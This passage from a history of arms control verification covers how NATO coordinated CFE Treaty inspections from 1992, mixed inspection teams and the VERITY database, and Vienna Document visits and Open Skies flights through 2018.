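The timetable also caused friction with the hosts. Eastern escorts complained that Americans arrived late at night or on weekends, when staffing was difficult. The escorts did not know about the three-day blocks. If an American team had agreed to wait until morning, it could have prevented another NATO team from starting an inspection a few hours later, so the Americans kept to the schedule and seemed inflexible. The schedule was probably not their only reason, since the agency also took pride in following the treaty to the letter.

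### Who got into Russia

The allies took a long time to negotiate the grid because most of them wanted to inspect Russia. Ukraine was a distant second, and there was much less interest in the other countries. Without coordination, the allies would have concentrated on Russia and left inspections elsewhere unused.

On the 1991 figures, Soviet forces accounted for about 182 of the 301 inspections, and the other five eastern states for about 119. If the allies had avoided inspecting those five, NATO would have left about 40 percent of its inspections unused.

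The grid limited this by making places in Russia scarce and visible. With two teams at a time, Russia had room for 80 block-length visits over the whole period, an average of five for each of the sixteen allies. An ally that wanted one could see who else wanted it, and the staff could suggest a trade for a less popular country or a later date. According to the history, this gave every ally at least some chance to inspect the countries that mattered to it.

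The published account does not show how many visits to Russia each ally received, how the staff settled disputes, or whether large allies did better than small ones.

### July to November 1992

The baseline period opened on 17 July 1992, and the first two NATO teams came from Canada and the United States. The Canadians arrived in Russia that day. The Americans sent their notice of inspection the same day and landed on 18 July, because the United States had read the start date as the first day a team could give notice, while Canada had read it as the first day a team could arrive.

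Washington had chosen the depot at Buy because the treaty data did not match U.S. satellite images. The 1991 Soviet declaration had listed 31 armored combat vehicles and no tanks there. Before the count began, the Russian hosts told the team that the depot now held 996 tanks and 301 armored combat vehicles, and explained when and from where the extra equipment had arrived.

The site at Buy had changed since the last data exchange, and the hosts were open about it. The inspectors counted everything twice and recorded 1,315 pieces of equipment. Their totals almost matched the new figures, but they disagreed with the hosts about how many of the older tanks were T-54s and how many were T-55s. A random choice of sites would probably have missed Buy.

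The one American challenge inspection also followed a lead. On 11 August a team landed in Minsk and asked to see an undeclared tank storage site at Urechye. Belarus agreed two hours later, and its officials said the site was part of a tank reserve base that Belarus was about to declare.

The formal system for telling allies about incoming inspections did not work well. When Russia sent a team to England on 20 July, diplomatic channels failed to pass the notice to the other allies as the treaty required. The American agency learned of the visit from a copy its British counterpart faxed two days ahead. The Federation of American Scientists' *First U.S. Liaison Mission* reports that the American, British, French and German agencies telephoned one another every day and exchanged reports by fax. Their staffs had got to know one another in practice inspections before the treaty took effect, and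 some of the Americans spoke their counterparts' languages.

Not every ally was part of that group. As late as 12 November, Greece told the United States about a Hungarian inspection that had begun two days earlier.

By the end of the baseline period, the United States had carried out 44 of its 45 inspections. On one further trip, a team flew to Moscow but had to reschedule because of bad weather at the inspection site. The history reports no case of an eastern state refusing an American inspection outright.

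Eastern states used fewer of their inspections. They carried out 23 of the 34 they could have made at American sites, 21 of them in Germany and none on NATO's northern or southern flanks. They had already fallen behind in August, and in September the United States withdrew some of the liaison teams it had placed around Europe to watch over its interests. Lack of money was probably one reason for the shortfall. Some eastern officials may also have cared less about the inspections than the Americans did. A Bulgarian inspector in Belgium said that the main goal had been signing the treaty, and that the inspections were "merely a formality".

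In November 1993, NATO announced that all parties together had made about 450 inspections. If the allies completed all 251 of theirs, the eastern states made about 200, roughly half of the 380 or so that NATO members had to accept under the 1991 count of objects. This is a loose estimate because the 450 may include visits to watch states destroy equipment, and some eastern states may have inspected one another. The American history gives 251 as the number of inspections NATO's teams had to carry out, and does not separately report how many they completed.

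### Getting in but not seeing everything

The more serious problem in 1992 was how much of a base inspectors could see. Under the rule American and Soviet negotiators worked out in 1990, a team inspecting one of several objects on a base could enter the whole base, including areas the units shared, except the parts that belonged exclusively to another object.

In August 1992 Russia, Belarus and Ukraine began to treat each object as a separate site with its own boundary, and escorts kept inspectors out of the shared areas. Lynn Hansen, the American ambassador to the treaty's Joint Consultative Group, gave the example of a dormitory whose left half belonged to one site and right half to another.

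The change also gave hosts more warning. Previously, a team named the site at the airport and the unit only after reaching the site, so the host had about an hour to prepare that unit. Once each unit became its own site, the team identified the unit when it named the site, and hosts had six to nine hours. Hansen warned that a host could use that time to move equipment across a road into an area the team could not enter.

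American inspectors recorded eight "ambiguities" over the issue. In the treaty, an ambiguity is a question that a team could not settle on the spot and noted in its report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site Access* gives the full account.

When Hansen raised the matter in Vienna on 23 September, Russian delegates promised to correct the site diagrams. A German team then inspected the same garrison, Naro-Fominsk near Moscow, to see whether the promise had reached the army, and an American team followed on 3 October.

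While the Americans were still on the base, a French team that included an American officer announced that it would inspect there too. The Russian general in charge wanted to refuse, because the treaty allowed only one team at a site. But Russia had insisted that every unit was a separate site, and the French had chosen a different unit, so he let them in.

Three days after the first American team left, a second arrived with a Danish and a French inspector. According to the American history, their presence was meant to show Russia that the complaint was not only American. The diagrams still had not changed, and the team recorded ambiguities at Naro-Fominsk and a second base.

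Several allies had therefore used inspections on the same garrison within about two weeks. The same number of visits to different sites would have checked more of the declared data but put less pressure on Russia to change its practice.

In November, Russian forces in Azerbaijan gave an American team diagrams that showed several units on one site, and the team had no trouble with access. Russia corrected its diagrams in the data it exchanged on 15 December 1992, a month after the baseline period ended, and later inspections confirmed the change. Belarus and Ukraine kept the narrower definition. American teams recorded ambiguities about it as late as February 1994 in Belarus and March 1995 in Ukraine.

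## Mixed inspection teams, shared data and new members, 1993–2006

The Danish and French inspectors who went to Naro-Fominsk in October 1992 traveled on an American team. The CFE Treaty allowed this, and from January 1993 NATO used the same rule to bring inspectors from the eastern states onto its teams. It later opened its inspection database to them.

### One nation led and others sent guests

The *Protocol on Inspection* required inspectors to be nationals of the inspecting state "or other States Parties", and it allowed a team to include people from countries other than the one that had requested the inspection. According to the American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, anyone on one member's accepted list of inspectors could serve on any other member's team.

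Each team had one lead nation, even when its inspectors came from several countries. The lead nation sent the notice, controlled the team and took responsibility for it. It also paid for travel to the point of entry and home again, while the host provided meals, lodging and transport in between. A team could have at most nine inspectors, so a lead nation that took three guests could send at most six of its own. The lead nation also had to make sure each part of the team could talk to the escorts in the agreed language, which limited where it could place a guest who did not speak it.

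The treaty's limits applied to the state that carried out the inspection, so an inspection by a mixed team counted only against the lead nation. If a Polish officer visited a Romanian base on an Italian team, Italy used one of its inspections and Poland used none. The visit also did not count toward the five inspections a year that Poland could make in Romania, a member of the same treaty group. A host could have any individual removed from another state's list of inspectors, but it could not refuse guest inspectors because of their nationality.

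### The offer of January 1993

On 26 and 27 January 1993 the VCC brought the heads of the eastern verification agencies to NATO headquarters and offered all 14 eastern members of the treaty places for their inspectors on NATO-led teams. The agency heads accepted. The Federation of American Scientists history names Belgium, the Netherlands, Britain and Germany as the strongest advocates of joint teams, joint training and shared treaty data. It attributes the pressure for cooperation to the political changes in Europe since the fall of the Berlin Wall.

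Another chapter of the Federation of American Scientists history gives a more practical motive. The eastern states were inspecting one another, because some of them were as interested in their neighbors' forces as in NATO's, and each of these visits to a declared site left NATO with one fewer inspection.

Inspections of equipment destruction had no quota, but the evidence could be gone before a NATO team arrived. In October 1993 Major Henry Storey led a multinational team to Trencin in Slovakia to confirm the destruction of 50 armored personnel carriers. A Hungarian team had confirmed 44 of them nine days earlier, and the Slovaks had since scrapped the remains, so Storey's team had no definite proof of the destruction. The same thing had happened to other NATO teams.

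NATO therefore offered Eastern governments seats on Western teams if they stopped leading inspections within their own group. They could ask for particular inspections, and the VCC would find places for them, so they would see their neighbors' bases without paying to lead a team. In return, NATO would keep more of the inspections. This resembled the 1992 bargain, in which some allies gave up inspections for seats on American teams.

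In March 1993 NATO said publicly that the program let eastern countries inspect one another without affecting the inspected country's passive quota, the number of inspections it had to accept. This was only partly right. Including guest inspectors on a team used up no extra quota, but the inspection itself still counted against the quota, as it would have if the whole team had come from the lead nation.

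Italy led the first mixed team, with inspectors from Poland, Hungary and Azerbaijan, to a declared site in Romania on 16 March 1993. The Federation of American Scientists' *Multinational Teams* records that the first eastern guest on an American team was Czech Lieutenant Colonel Oldrich Lacina, who went to inspect a fighter regiment at Taszar in Hungary on 28 April.

Brigadier General Heinz Loquai, the director of Germany's verification center, recalled that the inspected countries, especially those of the former Warsaw Pact, at first did not find it easy to understand why guests were coming. One reason may have been that they expected Western inspectors, but the teams now also included inspectors from neighboring countries. Loquai thought including guests was a good development and said that Germany had opened more than half of its inspections to them.

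Counts of the joint teams vary. In November 1993 NATO reported more than 60 joint inspections, covering both declared sites and the destruction of equipment. The American history counts 83 NATO-led multinational teams in Eastern Europe from 1993 to June 1994. In September 1994 NATO gave a total of almost 200 over 18 months. Going from 83 to almost 200 in three months would have required nearly 40 joint inspections a month, compared with about eight a month in 1993, so the figures must measure different things. The September total covered the forces of all 30 treaty members and may include inspections in Western countries and teams led by eastern states.

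### Western guests on eastern teams

The trade at most reduced the problem, since eastern states kept inspecting one another. Late in 1993 a few of them invited NATO members to send guest inspectors on these eastern teams, and the allies debated the offer for months. The United States was reluctant because it feared that taking part would encourage more of these inspections. It changed its policy in May 1994, reasoning that its inspectors would otherwise have no chance to see the sites.

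On 15 May 1994 Major Marc Lieber joined a Bulgarian team that inspected Romanian forces, and a day later another American went to Ukraine with a Polish team. In June, after at least two Americans had joined eastern-led teams, the VCC told the allied agencies that Western inspectors could do so. France, the Netherlands and Belgium also took part in many eastern-led inspections in 1994 and 1995. In September 1994 two Russian colonels traveled as guests on an American team that inspected a mechanized battalion at Oradea in Romania.

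The Federation of American Scientists history includes the On-Site Inspection Agency's count of its own work, which shows how much the United States came to rely on guest seats. The first column below combines declared-site, challenge and reduction inspections.

| Period | American-led inspections | Americans who joined other states' teams |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline period, July–November 1992 | 49 | 9 |
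| First reduction year, to November 1993 | 67 | 86 |
| Second reduction year, to November 1994 | 64 | 89 |
| Third reduction year, to November 1995 | 56 | 50 |
| Second check, November 1995–March 1996 | 38 | 56 |
| Total | 274 | 290 |

Another chapter of the history counts 12 reduction teams with American guests in the baseline period, so the figure of nine in the first row may be too low. Americans who traveled alone on other states' teams, known as "singletons", helped give the United States a place on about 70 percent of reduction inspections. Including guests from other countries on American teams took some extra effort, because the agency had to teach them its methods and train them for specific tasks, but the agency judged the additional access worth the effort.

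### Joint courses and seminars

In 1993 and 1994, 80 inspectors from eastern agencies took NATO's courses for inspectors and escorts at Oberammergau in Germany. Others attended a course at a Belgian army camp on monitoring the destruction of equipment. The eastern inspectors taught part of that course and described the destruction methods their countries were using, and the NATO inspectors explained how they would monitor them.

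The Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty* adds that the VCC held special seminars each year from 1992 to 1996 for the heads and senior staff of the agencies on both sides. These seminars were informal, and only the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna could settle a treaty dispute or change a rule. The seminars continued after the reduction period, and in May 2003 NATO was still inviting all 30 treaty members to the VCC's annual seminar to plan joint activities and agree on training needs.

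### The VERITY database

VERITY was NATO's computer database for the CFE Treaty, based at its headquarters in Brussels. It held the data NATO members declared each year on their forces, along with information from their inspection reports and from the inspections that monitored reductions. It ran 24 hours a day and included electronic mail.

Under the January 1993 plan, NATO members agreed to share all their data from reduction inspections through VERITY. In November they offered the 14 eastern states access to the whole system, and all but Armenia and Azerbaijan accepted. After NATO had trained the agencies' data managers in Brussels, the expanded system started in March 1994 with 28 of the treaty's 30 members.

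States gained access to the data before it included a full record of inspections. Until June 1994, VERITY recorded only the Western group's inspections, and no central database systematically recorded those by eastern states, especially their inspections of one another. As a result, there is no complete list of CFE inspections before that date. That month, most treaty members agreed to enter their own inspections in VERITY.

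VERITY had no legal status, so states still had to send their notices and annual declarations through the channels the treaty prescribed. In 1996 the members agreed to try to supply their annual data on diskette as well, but the written version remained the official one. Most NATO agencies nonetheless found VERITY useful for preparing inspections and following reductions across the treaty area.

The treaty prohibited public disclosure of inspection findings unless the inspecting state consented, but governments could still show one another their reports. The inspected state also knew much of what VERITY held, since it had escorted the team and signed its report. The history mentions no satellite images or other intelligence among VERITY's contents, so an ally could contribute a report without revealing why it had chosen the site.

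### What shared reports were worth

Shared data helped most when one team had to finish what another had started. In August 1992 Lieutenant Colonel John Pesterfield led five Americans, an Italian, a Belgian, a Canadian and a Briton to a repair plant at Wünsdorf in eastern Germany. The allies' agreement not to inspect one another evidently did not cover this kind of visit. His team recorded the serial numbers of 100 armored combat vehicles and watched the destruction of two. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the team passed its data to the VCC, and a follow-up team led by another country used it to prepare to check the remaining 98. Without the serial numbers, the second team would have had no easy way to tell whether the vehicles it saw were the same ones.

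A shared record could also have spared Major Storey a wasted trip to Trencin, if Hungary had entered its inspection at once. NATO would still have had to decide whether to accept a Hungarian report as proof. Its position was that members of the opposite group should be able to confirm every reduction, and with a database entry they could only rely on another state's report.

For declared sites, Koulik and Kokoski's probability model also shows that sharing reports makes an extra inspection less valuable to the government that pays for it. If one site in a hundred is in violation, a sixth inspection raises an ally's chance of finding a violation by almost one percentage point if it reads no one else's reports. For an ally that can read 300 reports, one more inspection adds only about 0.05 points, about one-nineteenth as much.

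This gives each government a reason to let the others do the inspecting, since it will see the results anyway. Something like this happened with reduction inspections, which many allies declined to lead because of the cost. But this reason holds only if a government trusts a foreign report as much as its own inspector's. Although the United States could read its allies' reports, it put its own people on other countries' teams nearly 300 times in under four years because it wanted a firsthand view.

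### Extra inspections on the flanks, 1996

The treaty set special limits on ground equipment in its northern and southern border regions, known as the flanks. Russia had asked since 1993 for an end to these limits, and in November 1995 it missed the deadline for meeting them. At their first review conference in May 1996, the treaty's members agreed on a compromise that made the flank zone smaller and allowed Russia to keep 7,900 tanks, armored vehicles and guns, instead of 4,360, in the original zone from 1999 (Zellner and Dunay 1998, *When the Past Meets the Future*).

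The compromise also gave other members more ways to check what Russia kept there. The *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation of the Treaty* (1996, Dutch government copy on Overheid.nl) required Russia to supply data on the original zone every six months, as well as its annual declaration, and to accept up to ten supplementary inspections a year on top of its passive quota. These inspections covered units in the areas removed from the zone (the Pskov, Volgograd and Astrakhan regions and part of Rostov) and units with equipment that Russia had listed as "to be removed". Ukraine had to accept one extra inspection a year in the Odessa region.

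The ten additional inspections were a substantial increase, equal to what a state would have owed for about 67 more objects of verification at the ordinary rate of 15 percent.

The inspecting state had to pay for each supplementary inspection at commercial rates, whereas in an ordinary inspection the host provided food, lodging and local transport. It could make a separate trip for the supplementary inspection or save travel costs by combining it with another inspection.

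Supplementary inspections also could not outnumber ordinary ones at the same group of sites that year. To use all ten in Russia, members first had to use ten inspections from Russia's ordinary quota at those sites. Without coordination, one ally might have used an ordinary inspection in Pskov and another might have taken the extra visit it made possible. The agreement does not reserve these visits for any state, and the public record does not show how the VCC divided them.

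The members applied the inspection provisions provisionally from 31 May 1996. Only 12 of the 30 had approved the agreement by the December deadline, so the members extended the deadline by five months. The last approvals arrived on 15 May 1997.

### New allies in the other treaty group

The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined NATO in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004. All six stayed in the eastern group of the CFE Treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that the Western group never included the newer allies. The treaty allowed this because its drafters expected the Warsaw Pact to dissolve and so wrote of "groups of States Parties" instead of alliances.

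The six were now NATO allies but still belonged to Russia's group under the treaty. The main limits on inspections at that time were as follows.

| Inspecting state | Inspected state | Most inspections a year under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Older ally, such as Germany | Russia | Half of Russia's passive quota |
| New ally, such as Poland | Russia | Five |
| Russia | Older ally | Half of that ally's passive quota |
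| Russia | New ally | Five |
| Older ally | New ally | Half of that ally's passive quota |

In every row, the inspected state's remaining quota could reduce the number further.

The figure in the last row probably fell to zero. The sixteen older allies had agreed in 1990 not to inspect one another, and it would have been odd to keep inspecting countries that had since joined them. No public text confirms that they extended the agreement to the new members. If they did, they lost the inspections they had been making in the six countries.

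The counts of February 1991 allow a rough estimate of that loss. The eastern states other than the Soviet Union then had 597 of the group's 1,507 objects of verification, or about 40 percent. By 2004 all of them had joined NATO, Czechoslovakia as two separate states. At the final rate of 15 percent, the 1991 counts would have given the older allies about 226 inspections a year before enlargement and 136 after it. The real numbers were probably lower because forces had shrunk since 1991, and the eastern states' share may have changed too.

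Enlargement did not make up for this with more inspections of Russia. It gave NATO six more members able to lead inspections there, but their visits counted against the same passive quota. If Russia had 200 objects, it would have had to accept 30 inspections a year at the ordinary rate, whichever allies led them. The three allies that joined in 1999 could have made up to 15 of these, and all six new allies together up to 30.

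The new allies' formal entitlements were also of little use to them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, one group's active quota generally equaled the other group's passive quota. Poland's share was therefore mainly the right to inspect Western countries, which were now its allies. If Poland and the other five did not use those inspections, Russia, Belarus and the rest of the eastern group could carry out more of them.

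Mixed teams let allies get around the limit of five inspections a year. When a Polish officer joined a German-led team in Russia, the inspection counted as Germany's, so Poland could send officers to Russia more than five times a year. The new allies could also help plan the schedule. WikiLeaks' *cable 07USNATO648* (2007), a leaked American report, shows Romania proposing a text at the December 2007 VCC meeting that allocated CFE inspections.

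Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia, which also joined NATO in 2004, were not parties to the CFE Treaty. They neither made nor received inspections under it, and their officers could not join other allies' CFE teams because every inspector had to be a national of a treaty member.

In November 1999 the members signed an agreement in Istanbul that would have removed the distinction between the groups, set limits for each country and allowed other European states to join. All 30 had to ratify it. Dunay's *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not* reports that only Belarus and Ukraine had done so three years later, and that NATO members held back while Russia kept more equipment in the North Caucasus than the flank limits allowed. Dunay thought the agreement was unlikely to take effect before 2005. At the end of 2006 it was still not in force, and Poland and Russia remained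 in the same treaty group.

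## Coordinating Vienna Document visits and Open Skies flights, 1992–2022

The VCC could divide CFE inspections because the treaty reserved most of the eastern states' passive quotas for NATO. The Vienna Document reserved no inspections for any state or alliance, and in 2007 thirty of the 56 OSCE members were outside NATO. If the VCC had assigned Germany a June inspection in Russia, then Sweden, Switzerland and Ukraine could have used up all three inspections Russia had to accept that year by February.

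A fixed division would also have served only a few allies, because a host could refuse a second inspection by the same state in one year. Even if NATO had won all three places in Russia, only three of the 26 allies would have led an inspection there.

The allies therefore coordinated their plans instead of dividing a quota. Governments told the VCC which countries they wanted to visit, one ally led each visit, and others could send guest inspectors to join its team. Most of the evidence comes from American documents from 2006 to 2009, several of them leaked cables, so it covers American decisions much better than those of the other allies.

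### Choosing countries for 2008

Under the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006), U.S. military planners worked with the Defense Intelligence Agency and the regional commands to draw up a national list of countries to inspect. Agencies in Washington then agreed on guidance for the VCC. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had absorbed the On-Site Inspection Agency, led the teams.

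The allies had little time each year to coordinate their visits. OSCE members exchanged data on their forces by 15 December, and a state's quota of evaluation visits depended on how many units it reported, so nobody knew before then how many visits would be available the next year. In 2007, NATO's Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC) met on 19 December, four days after the deadline and less than two weeks before the new quotas took effect.

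The public account of that meeting is the U.S. Mission to NATO's *RFG and Readout of VCC and VCC Experts Meeting* (2007), the leaked cable that also described Romania's proposal on CFE inspections. The United States took the lead for inspections in Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kazakhstan and Russia. Richard Olson, the diplomat who signed the cable, did not explain how the committee chose between allies that wanted to inspect the same country, or who took the other places in Russia. This arrangement applied only among allies, so the American team still had to get its request to Moscow before states outside NATO used the places.

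The United States and Bulgaria exchanged seats on evaluation visits, so each government saw two countries while leading only one visit. The United States would lead a visit to Croatia, which was not yet a NATO member, with a Bulgarian guest, and Bulgaria would lead one to Bosnia and Herzegovina with an American guest.

Inviting guest inspectors let more allies take part in the scarce inspections, but limits on team membership kept the number small. An inspection team had four inspectors from at most three countries, and the guests from any one country could not outnumber the lead nation's inspectors. A lead nation that sent two of its own people could take one guest from each of two allies. Three NATO-led inspections in Russia could therefore have included at most nine of the 26 allies, and the other 17 would have had to rely on their reports. Guests' governments might also have had to pay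 for their travel, since the American instruction noted that leading a team did not oblige the United States to do so.

In November 2008, Russia created a further difficulty for mixed teams by announcing that inspectors from countries without a visa-free travel agreement could get visas on arrival only at Kaliningrad, St. Petersburg and three Moscow airports. Those landing elsewhere needed a visa beforehand, and the host chose the point of entry. The U.S. State Department's *OSCE/FSC* (2009) warned that this could affect guests on American teams, although those teams had entered only through Moscow and St. Petersburg since 1992. The VCC's experts left the matter to the delegations in Vienna, where Russian officials said in March 2009 that the new rules fully complied with the Vienna Document.

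The allies could accept this looser system partly because each visit mattered less than a CFE inspection. Inspectors had no right to enter the barracks, vehicles or aircraft inside the area they were searching. An evaluation visit lasted up to 12 hours. The Joint Chiefs described it as a way to get a general impression of whether a state's data were valid, without the strict counting that the CFE Treaty required.

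### The rush for places

Most of the competition concerned Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Georgia, according to the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *FSC* (2008), a leaked report on the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body that oversees the Vienna Document. The United States had claimed the lead in two of the four countries.

Some governments sent their requests early to be sure of a place, and Russia objected. In June 2008 it persuaded the forum's chair to urge "strict" compliance with the time limits for requests, and OSCE staff agreed to compile figures on compliance for the rest of the year. Russia had first wanted a formal decision, but other delegations refused because a decision would have reopened the text of the Vienna Document.

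Germany proposed a larger change: splitting the inspection year into three parts, each with its own share of the quota, and starting the year in April, when the weather suited both exercises and inspections. The Americans replied that the plan was too complicated and did not address the underlying problem, that too many states wanted to inspect the same few countries. They preferred voluntary restraint, arrangements within regions and bilateral deals. Germany withdrew the plan after wide criticism.

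The figures support the American diagnosis. Sweden put the number of inspections in 2008 at 109, according to the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *AIAM March 3-4* (2009). The Vienna Document's area covers 54 of the OSCE's 56 members, all except the United States and Canada, and these states could have been asked to accept 162 inspections, or three each. About a third of the available inspections went unused while states competed for the few in Russia and its neighbors.

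But the American reply did not address the problem the German plan was meant to solve. With one place in each third of the year, Russia would still have received only three inspections, but at least one would have been available in the summer or autumn. The Netherlands made a similar complaint in March 2009, that states used up the quotas on minor activities, leaving none for significant exercises. It suggested a "gentlemen's agreement" not to misuse inspections. Belgium answered that each state had the right to decide when to inspect.

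### Coordinating with states outside NATO

States outside NATO could take the same places, so an agreement among allies alone could not prevent a rush. The VCC's minutes from the meeting before December 2007 recorded an agreement to discuss coordination with non-members in Vienna, where the heads of national verification agencies were to meet during the OSCE's yearly review of the Vienna Document. The OSCE's *Agenda and Modalities of the Eighteenth Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting* (2007) had set that review for 4 and 5 March 2008.

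At the December meeting, the American delegate said that Washington had not agreed to such a discussion and that its head of verification would not be able to discuss policy. The chairman, a member of NATO's international staff, then interpreted the minutes more narrowly, saying that the VCC itself would return to the question after the Vienna meeting and take account of any views expressed there.

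The American objection followed an apparent attempt at wider coordination. In March 2008 the heads of verification met the day before the review. The U.S. mission reported that, "unlike 2007", they did not make policy recommendations or try to coordinate inspection schedules. This implies that they had tried to coordinate schedules in 2007, when other states' agencies also attended.

Olson gave no further reason for the objection, but two are plausible. A meeting of all the OSCE's verification agencies would presumably have included Russia's, and host states could have learned from a schedule discussed there who was coming and when. The Americans may also have wanted diplomats rather than inspectors to make policy. Neither reason rules out coordination with friendly neutral states, and a few months later the United States recommended regional and bilateral arrangements.

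Such arrangements already existed. At the same VCC meeting, Norway reported that the Nordic and Baltic states had met in November to discuss arms control, including the coordination of Vienna Document visits. Sweden and Finland, which were not yet NATO members, planned no Vienna Document activities before 15 March. This was useful for the allies to know, because the places in Russia were usually taken early in the year, and two likely competitors would not be seeking them then.

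Some allies also formed teams with neutral Switzerland. Italy and Switzerland asked to inspect Tajikistan in 2007, but the Tajik government refused, citing bad weather and an energy crisis. Uzbekistan turned away a German-Swiss team in 2008 without giving a reason. Joint teams were an easy way to coordinate because the partners used one quota slot instead of competing for two, and they didn't have to share their wider plans.

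France reopened the question of the agencies' meeting when it chaired the forum in early 2009. With support from Britain and Sweden, it moved the meeting from March to December to coincide with the exchange of data. The State Department complained that France had barely consulted the allies, and doubted that December was a better date. But December was the natural time to coordinate visits, because governments would have the new data and would not yet have used the next year's quotas.

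### Proposals for larger quotas and teams

At their November 2007 talks, the Nordic and Baltic states had also agreed to work on a paper about larger inspection teams. The VCC's experts took up that idea, along with the method for calculating quotas, the use of digital cameras and briefings by military commanders. By January 2009 they had no common position on any of the four. The United States wanted the allies to stay united but held that any state could raise any topic in Vienna, so the committee's lack of agreement did not stop any ally from raising these topics there.

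At a meeting in March 2009, Denmark proposed increasing inspection teams from four members to five and evaluation teams from three to four. Norway proposed that states voluntarily accept twice as many evaluation visits, so a country with 130 units would have received six a year instead of three. Norway had told the meeting that its forces were shrinking. Because smaller armies received fewer visits, doubling the rate would have offset some of the decline.

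The allies were divided. Canada, the Czech Republic and Greece supported both papers. Greece and Slovakia warned about the cost during a financial crisis, as did Kazakhstan. Belgium doubted that increasing the number of visits would improve their quality, but supported a larger evaluation quota. The Netherlands was willing to discuss the papers but opposed raising the quotas.

Denmark and Norway argued that their proposals would save money because states would make fewer inspections and more evaluation visits, which cost less. That holds only if governments treated evaluation visits as a substitute for inspections. An evaluation visit checks a declared unit, so it could not replace a search for an undeclared exercise. But the proposals could have saved money if, as the Danish paper suggested, states were using inspections mainly because they had run out of evaluation visits.

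A fifth inspector would have brought in fewer new countries than Denmark hoped, because a team of four could already include the maximum of three nationalities. But it would have let the lead nation keep three of its own inspectors and still take two foreign ones, which might have made it more willing to offer the seats. Sweden valued the meetings among inspectors as a way to build confidence, and said the 2008 inspections had brought together more than 1,000 arms control staff. Italy replied that good relations were not the purpose of an inspection.

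The ceilings on visits did not change, and Russia later stopped exchanging data under the document.

### From national bids to Open Skies flights

The Open Skies Treaty offered more room for planning, because its members divided each year's flights in advance. According to Spitzer's *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (2018), the United States initiated an agreement among the NATO allies not to fly over one another. Hungary and Romania had run a bilateral scheme of flights since 1991 and had to end it after they joined NATO.

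Under the agreement, allies flew mostly over Russia and Belarus, with a few flights over countries such as Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Russia used its full quota of 42 flights, mostly over NATO members, and covered nearly all of them. In 2017 Russia flew over the United States seven times, and the United States flew over Russia and Belarus 16 times.

The same agreement gave the allies more information. Any member of the treaty could obtain the images from any flight, so the images from one ally's flight over Russia were available to all of them. The Russian Foreign Ministry complained that Russia could not get images of NATO countries this way, because they did not photograph one another. The complaint was largely fair, although Ukraine flew over seven NATO members in 2017, including Poland and Turkey, and Russia could have asked for those images.

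Unlike the sign-up grid for CFE inspections, the Open Skies schedule came from talks that included Russia. *Open Skies* (U.S. Mission to the OSCE, 2008) set out the steps for the 2009 flights.

| Date in 2008 | Step |
|---|---|
| By mid-September | The United States circulates its bid for flights in 2009 |
| 9–10 October | Members divide the flights at a workshop that Germany organizes, and start to deconflict flights over the most popular countries |
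| End of October | The Open Skies Consultative Commission adopts the distribution by consensus |
| By 15 November | Members settle the timing of flights for January to March 2009 |

Members then settled the timing of the later flights quarter by quarter. The American mission did not mention the VCC at any of these steps. Allies may have compared their bids in Brussels first, but the formal decisions came from Vienna.

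Russia helped write the Open Skies timetable, unlike the CFE grid, so it could not mistake the schedule for stubbornness on NATO's part. Knowing roughly when a flight would come also did less harm than it would have for a CFE inspection, because the crew disclosed its route only about 24 hours before takeoff. The host could still use that time to cover sensitive equipment, so the flights suited bases, airfields and other things that a state could not easily hide or move.

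Members could also concentrate their flights when they needed to. Between April and July 2014, Western states flew about twenty missions over the Russian regions bordering Ukraine, using nearly half the yearly quota for Russia and Belarus.

### Sharing flights and aircraft

According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, a state with a right to an Open Skies flight could use its own aircraft or join another member's mission. Sharing missions eased the competition for flights over Russia and reduced the need for aircraft, which were expensive and scarce.

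The larger members could be short of planes too. Germany lost its Open Skies aircraft in a mid-air collision in 1997, and its parliament did not approve money for a replacement until 2015. In the meantime, Germany had to carry out its missions without its own aircraft. One solution was to share equipment, as several allies did through the Pod Group, whose members could mount a common set of sensors on C-130 transport planes. In September 2008 the group was due to certify equipment together with Romania in Bucharest.

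The United States had more flights than it wanted to make with its own planes, so it looked for partners who could supply a plane. In 2008 it arranged shared missions with Turkey and, for the first time, with Poland and Georgia. The governments negotiated these deals themselves, and the commission then revised that year's distribution three times to include them. Georgia and the United States flew their shared mission over Russia from 28 to 31 July, days before Georgia and Russia went to war.

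In May 2008 other Open Skies delegations learned that Britain could no longer pay to run and repair its aging aircraft. It would accept flights over its own territory but stop flying over other countries. The United States protested and offered to share a flight on an American plane. Britain changed its mind and planned to continue in 2009 with partners or leased aircraft.

Smaller Open Skies members shared flights or limited their participation. In 2017 Ukraine joined three missions over Russia, led by the United States, Canada and Sweden. The Baltic states flew one mission a year over the nearest Russian military district. The Benelux countries let others fly over them but flew no missions of their own.

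The table separates the VCC's work from what governments settled elsewhere.

| Question | How governments settled it |
|---|---|
| Which ally would lead a Vienna Document visit to which country | In the VCC |
| How many Vienna Document visits a state had to accept | By consensus of the OSCE members in Vienna |
| When Sweden and Finland planned to visit | In Nordic-Baltic talks, which Norway reported to the VCC |
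| Whether allies would fly over one another | By an internal NATO agreement |
| How many Open Skies flights each state could make over Russia | In the Open Skies Consultative Commission |
| Who would share an Open Skies flight | Between the partners, with the commission recording the result |

### The deadlock of 2018

Open Skies avoided the Vienna Document's yearly rush, but any of its 34 members could block the distribution of flights. Georgia did so in October 2017, when Russia asked for a flight over Georgian territory.

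From 2004 to 2011 Russia made one Open Skies flight a year over Georgia, shared with Britain, and in 2007 Georgia joined Norway on a flight over Russia. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognized Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometers of the border with a non-member country, and in May 2010 Russia used this rule to reject the route of an American and Romanian flight near Abkhazia. Georgia, which regards Abkhazia as its own territory, announced in April 2012 that it would accept no more flights with Russian participation.

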